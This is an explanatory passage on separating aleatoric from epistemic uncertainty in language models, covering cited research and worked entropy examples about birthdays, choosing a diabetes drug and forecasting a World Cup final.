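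Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic amount of data, because nobody has an infinite amount. They also show that disagreement between hypotheses can be a poor forecast of how far data will reduce entropy. For the learner that considered every bias equally likely, disagreement was 0.19 nats. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will not reduce the entropy, and if it always lands heads, they will reduce it by the full 0.69 nats.

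Like entropy, the decision-based measure misses confident errors. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that people need to check a model against the world before they trust it.

### What has to stay fixed

The distinction also has defenders. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) argue that the split depends on a stated setup, and that its alleged failures come from particular formulas or unstated assumptions. Li and colleagues hold that the two uncertainties have fundamentally different meanings if engineers are clear about their assumptions. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms are meaningful once researchers say which resource could change, such as data, computing power or model size.

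The two kinds can be distinguished even on a strict view of probability as belief. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that probabilities always express a person's rational degree of belief, but still separates beliefs based on a known frequency from those that reflect missing knowledge.

For a language model, the line between ambiguity and ignorance is fixed only if the question, the information the model can use or obtain, and the standard for a correct answer all stay the same. How much the line depends on these choices varies from case to case.

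The line is firmest for a birthday. Only one date is right, so all of a model's uncertainty about it is epistemic. More web text would help if web pages give the date, but if only a civil register records it, the model needs a different source. If several people share the name, the question is also underspecified.

A birthday that doesn't appear in the training data is still a real date, and a user who asks for it is better off with "I don't know" than with a random guess. A developer who couldn't get more data might still call the uncertainty irreducible, and Kalai and colleagues' proof treats unseen birthdays as if someone picked them at random.

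The standard of correctness matters much more when a user asks for one treatment among several. Suppose a model asked for a type 2 diabetes medication assigns 60% probability to metformin, 25% to a sulfonylurea and 15% to a DPP-4 inhibitor. This distribution has an entropy of 0.94 nats.

| Standard of correctness | What the spread means |
|---|---|
| Any accepted treatment is right | The model is choosing among right answers and cannot be wrong |
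| The probabilities should match how often doctors prescribe each drug | It is all aleatoric if doctors prescribe them in these proportions |
| Only the best drug for this patient is right | It may reflect missing facts about the patient, gaps in the model's medical knowledge or questions that research hasn't settled |

Tomov and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia frequencies uses a standard like the one in the middle row. A patient probably cares about the standard in the last row, where the model should ask about other illnesses and medicines before it answers.

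Uncertainty about a future event can change from one kind to the other while the model stays the same. Suppose that the night before the 2026 men's World Cup final, a model gives each finalist a 50% chance, while the best forecasters can pick a favourite with a 70% chance of winning. Their knowledge would lower the entropy from 0.69 to 0.61 nats. The model's ignorance accounts for the 0.08 difference, and the remaining 0.61 is aleatoric relative to what anyone could find out that evening. The day after the match, the model may give the same probabilities to the same prompt, but all 0.69 nats now come from ignorance, because a search would remove them.
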